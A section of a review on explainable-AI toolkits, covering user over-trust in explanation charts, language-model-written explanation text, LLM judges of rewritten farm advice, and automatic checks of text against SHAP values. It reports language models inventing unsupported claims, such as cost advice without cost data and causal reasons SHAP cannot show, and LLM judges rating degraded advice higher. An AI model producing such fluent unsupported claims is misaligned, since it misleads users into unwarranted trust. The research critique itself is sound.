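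Many participants could not read the charts well enough to judge them. Depending on the chart, only 2% to 6% accurately described what the score axis meant, and about half did not understand it at all. People with more machine-learning experience read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. Non-experts, who are supposed to benefit most from automatic toolkits, would probably do worse.

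Some participants also trusted the tools because they were public and popular. Labelling one explanation as the best could have a similar effect. Kaur et al. (2024) cite several other studies in which practitioners and lay users misused or over-trusted such tools.

### Trust and judgement

Adding text can make charts easier to read. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people seven explanation charts, each with and without text written by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI language model. On five-point scales, the text raised perceived understanding from 3.61 to 3.96 and trust in the prediction from 3.76 to 4.01. People who rarely used explanation tools gained the most.

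Participants rated statements such as "I understand how the model works", but the experiment did not test whether their ratings were accurate. They spent only about 5% longer on pages with text, even though each text had six parts, and this difference could be due to chance. Text may have made the charts quicker to read, or participants may have skimmed the text.

Some of the text could also increase trust without explaining the prediction. The text beside a heatmap of a circuit board included a result from an earlier study, in which such heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. That result gives users a reason to trust the heatmap without looking at it. The experiment didn't test whether fluent text would also raise trust in wrong explanations, because it included no deliberately wrong ones. In a small study reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language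 Models* (2025), one participant said that the more explanation ChatGPT gave, the more they could rely on the answer.

An explanation can increase users' trust in an AI's decisions without helping them judge those decisions. *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024) tested six methods with users. Grad-CAM, LRP and confidence scores did best at making people trust the AI's decisions, but only confidence scores, which just show how certain the model is, substantially helped them judge a decision. PnPXAI offers both Grad-CAM and LRP, and choosing between them by user trust would show little about whether either helps people spot mistakes.

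Other researchers measure reliance, meaning whether people follow the AI's advice. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) tested counterfactual explanations, which tell users what changes to the input would change the output. Explanations that gave a range of values increased reliance compared with no explanation, while those that gave a single value had no significant effect. The increase disappeared when the researchers hid key features from participants. So an explanation's form and the information around it, as well as its faithfulness, can matter to users. PnPXAI offers neither kind of counterfactual.

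Relying more on an AI helps people only when the AI is right. In an experiment with 274 people, *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared explanations based on features, examples or both. The effects on reliance varied with how well people performed and how complex the task was. The type of explanation that works best on average may therefore be a poor choice for a particular user.

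### Rewriting an explanation over eleven rounds

A toolkit could also use a language model to improve how an explanation reads. Yamaguchi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) to Explore Better Explanations*. They trained a random forest to predict rice yields from soil, weather and farming practices, using 66 observations from one Japanese farm over three years. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, received a SHAP chart explaining the forest's predictions and wrote advice for farmers. In each of ten further rounds, it wrote code for extra analyses and used the results to revise the advice.

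Twelve crop scientists and 14 language models scored all 11 versions from 1 to 7 without knowing their order.

| Version | Crop scientists | Language models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Round 0 | 3.68 | 4.78 |
| Best round | 4.91 (Round 3) | 6.21 (Round 4) |
| Round 10 | 2.64 | 5.18 |

The early revisions made the advice more specific. In round 0, the advice was to use shallow flooding during hot periods. In round 3, it included water depths in centimetres and a check that daily maximum temperatures stayed above 25°C for the first 40 days after transplanting. Later rounds added more analysis, and the advice became longer and less practical.

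The scores average seven criteria: specificity, clarity, conciseness, practicality, relevance to the context, attention to costs, and scientific credibility. None of them measures faithfulness, so a crop scientist could rate a temperature threshold as credible even if it didn't match what the forest had learned.

The scores for attention to costs show the problem best. The crop scientists gave their highest scores on this criterion in Rounds 7 and 8, although the dataset contained no economic information. Advice can score well by discussing costs, whether or not any data support it, so optimizing for this criterion would favor made-up claims from the language model.

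On average, the language models scored every criterion 1.4 to 2.3 points higher than the crop scientists did. The models and the scientists ranked the rounds in a broadly similar order, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.90, so Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest using the models to decide when to stop. But the models scored Round 10 above Round 0, while the scientists scored it more than a point below. A toolkit that used these models to choose between the first and last versions would have kept the one the scientists rated lower.

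The choice of judge also matters. Scores from Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro peaked within one round of the scientists' scores on seven of eight measures (the seven criteria and their average). Scores from Claude Sonnet 4, which had written the advice, did so on only one. Yamaguchi and colleagues recommend screening several judges against expert scores and leaving out models related to the one that wrote the advice. This seems sensible, but it would only make the judges better at predicting what experts find useful. Quality may also start to fall at a different point for newer models and other subjects, and no farmers tested the advice.

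### Checking the text against the attribution

Software can check part of what the crop scientists were not asked to judge. He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, built a system that compares a written explanation with the SHAP values it describes:

1. A language model writes a short text about the four most important features.
2. A second agent extracts each feature's rank, the direction of its effect and its value from the text.
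3. A simple program compares these with the SHAP table and lists any errors.
4. The first agent corrects the text, and the check runs again.

In one example, the text about a student's predicted exam result gave the wrong value for how often the student went out, reversed the effect of weekend drinking and swapped the ranks of two features. Readers can easily miss such errors because the text still reads well.

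He and Martens tested the system on 100 predictions from five datasets. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the number of texts with at least one detected error fell from 30 to 6 after one revision and to 3 after two. Adding a critic that gave detailed instructions for fixing each error did worse, leaving 9 texts with detected errors.

They also tried an agent that improved the flow of the text, but it made the ranking of features less accurate on four of the five datasets. One likely cause is that the system usually infers a feature's rank from its position in the text, so moving a sentence can change the apparent ranking.

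The check covers only ranks, directions and values, so it would not catch an invented reason for a feature's effect. One text included the claim that a student's past failures showed low engagement with education, which a SHAP value cannot show. The check also counts a missing value as correct, so the writer can remove an error by replacing a wrong number with "many". The same kind of check guides the revisions and counts the remaining errors, so the final figure of 3 does not come from a fully independent test.

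The larger limitation is that the system assumes the SHAP values are faithful to the model. If they are wrong, the text it helps produce will repeat the error. The system is still a useful last step for a toolkit that adds text to its explanations, because it can stop the text from introducing new errors. A similar check could have flagged the discussion of costs in the rice study, since no cost variable appeared in the SHAP results.

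### One explanation or several

The main argument for presenting a single explanation is that users choose badly when given several. The router that Vlases and Morrison propose is based on the same premise. The results from Kaur and colleagues give this premise some support, because people who can't read a chart are unlikely to choose well from a set of fourteen.

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reports that 84% of the practitioners interviewed had encountered explanations that disagreed, and it found no principled method that practitioners used to resolve the conflicts. Without such a method, people may pick the explanation that looks right, which would have much the same effect as o-MEGA's weight for plausibility.

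The argument against showing only one explanation is that it hides uncertainty. In Rawal and colleagues' diabetes example, a doctor who saw only the SHAP result would not know that Integrated Gradients gave body mass index the opposite effect.

Some experiments suggest that counter-explanations, which argue against a model's prediction, can reduce over-reliance on the model. In *Dissenting Explanations* (2023), they had this effect on people using a model to help identify deceptive reviews. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), showing counter-explanations only when users' trust was high reduced over-reliance by 10% to 23% and improved the accuracy of final decisions by 8% to 20%. Showing them every time helped less, and in one setting highly trusting users did worse when they always saw counter-explanations than when they saw none.

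These results apply only partly to toolkits. A dissenting explanation gives a reason to doubt the model's answer. But when LIME and SHAP disagree, they are explaining the same answer, so their disagreement is a reason to doubt the explanations and is little evidence of whether the answer is correct. A user who confuses these two kinds of disagreement might reject a good prediction.

*XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface closer to what a toolkit could offer. It shows LIME, Kernel SHAP and TreeSHAP (a fast version of SHAP for tree models) side by side, along with rules extracted from the same random forest. Three specialists found it useful for avoiding over-trust, but the one without a background in explainable AI had more difficulty connecting the rules with the attributions. The study is very small and doesn't show that non-experts could use such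 a display.

The interface also has two weaknesses as a test of faithfulness. Kernel SHAP and TreeSHAP both estimate Shapley values, so agreement between them is weak evidence that either reflects the model. Users are also supposed to use their knowledge of the subject to resolve contradictions between explanations. This favours plausible explanations over faithful ones when the model relies on a shortcut, as the newsgroup classifier did.

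Showing people more explanations may not correct a misunderstanding. For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about a model used to decide credit card limits. The participants saw a SHAP attribution, a counterfactual, and curves showing how the model's score changes as one feature varies. They generally understood what each explanation showed. But when they wanted to know something an explanation did not show, they often made up an answer without realizing it. For example, some treated properties of the curves as evidence of how important a feature was.

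Showing all three explanations on a dashboard did not reliably correct these mistakes. A chatbot that matched each question to a suitable technique, much like Vlases and Morrison's router, did not reliably correct them either. A router may still help people choose their first explanation, but it can leave an existing misreading uncorrected.

Xuan and colleagues therefore changed the chatbot to tell users when an explanation could not support their conclusion, and then offer a different explanation that could answer their question. In an online study with 316 people, the change made participants significantly better at recognizing unsupported conclusions for both attributions and the curves.

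For non-experts, the best default is probably one explanation with a short statement of what it can't show, plus a warning when a similarly good explainer contradicts it on something important. Fourteen explainers form 91 pairs, and some pair will almost always disagree about something, so users would soon learn to ignore the warnings if a toolkit reported every conflict. The toolkit could warn users only when the explainers' scores are too close to separate and the conflict might change what the user does.

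In the diabetes example, the warning could show the doctor that the methods give opposite directions for the effect of body mass index, and include an option to run the model with higher and lower values. Researchers would still need to test such warnings with users, and should include cases where the model is wrong. If every prediction in a study were correct, any explanation that increased trust would appear to help.
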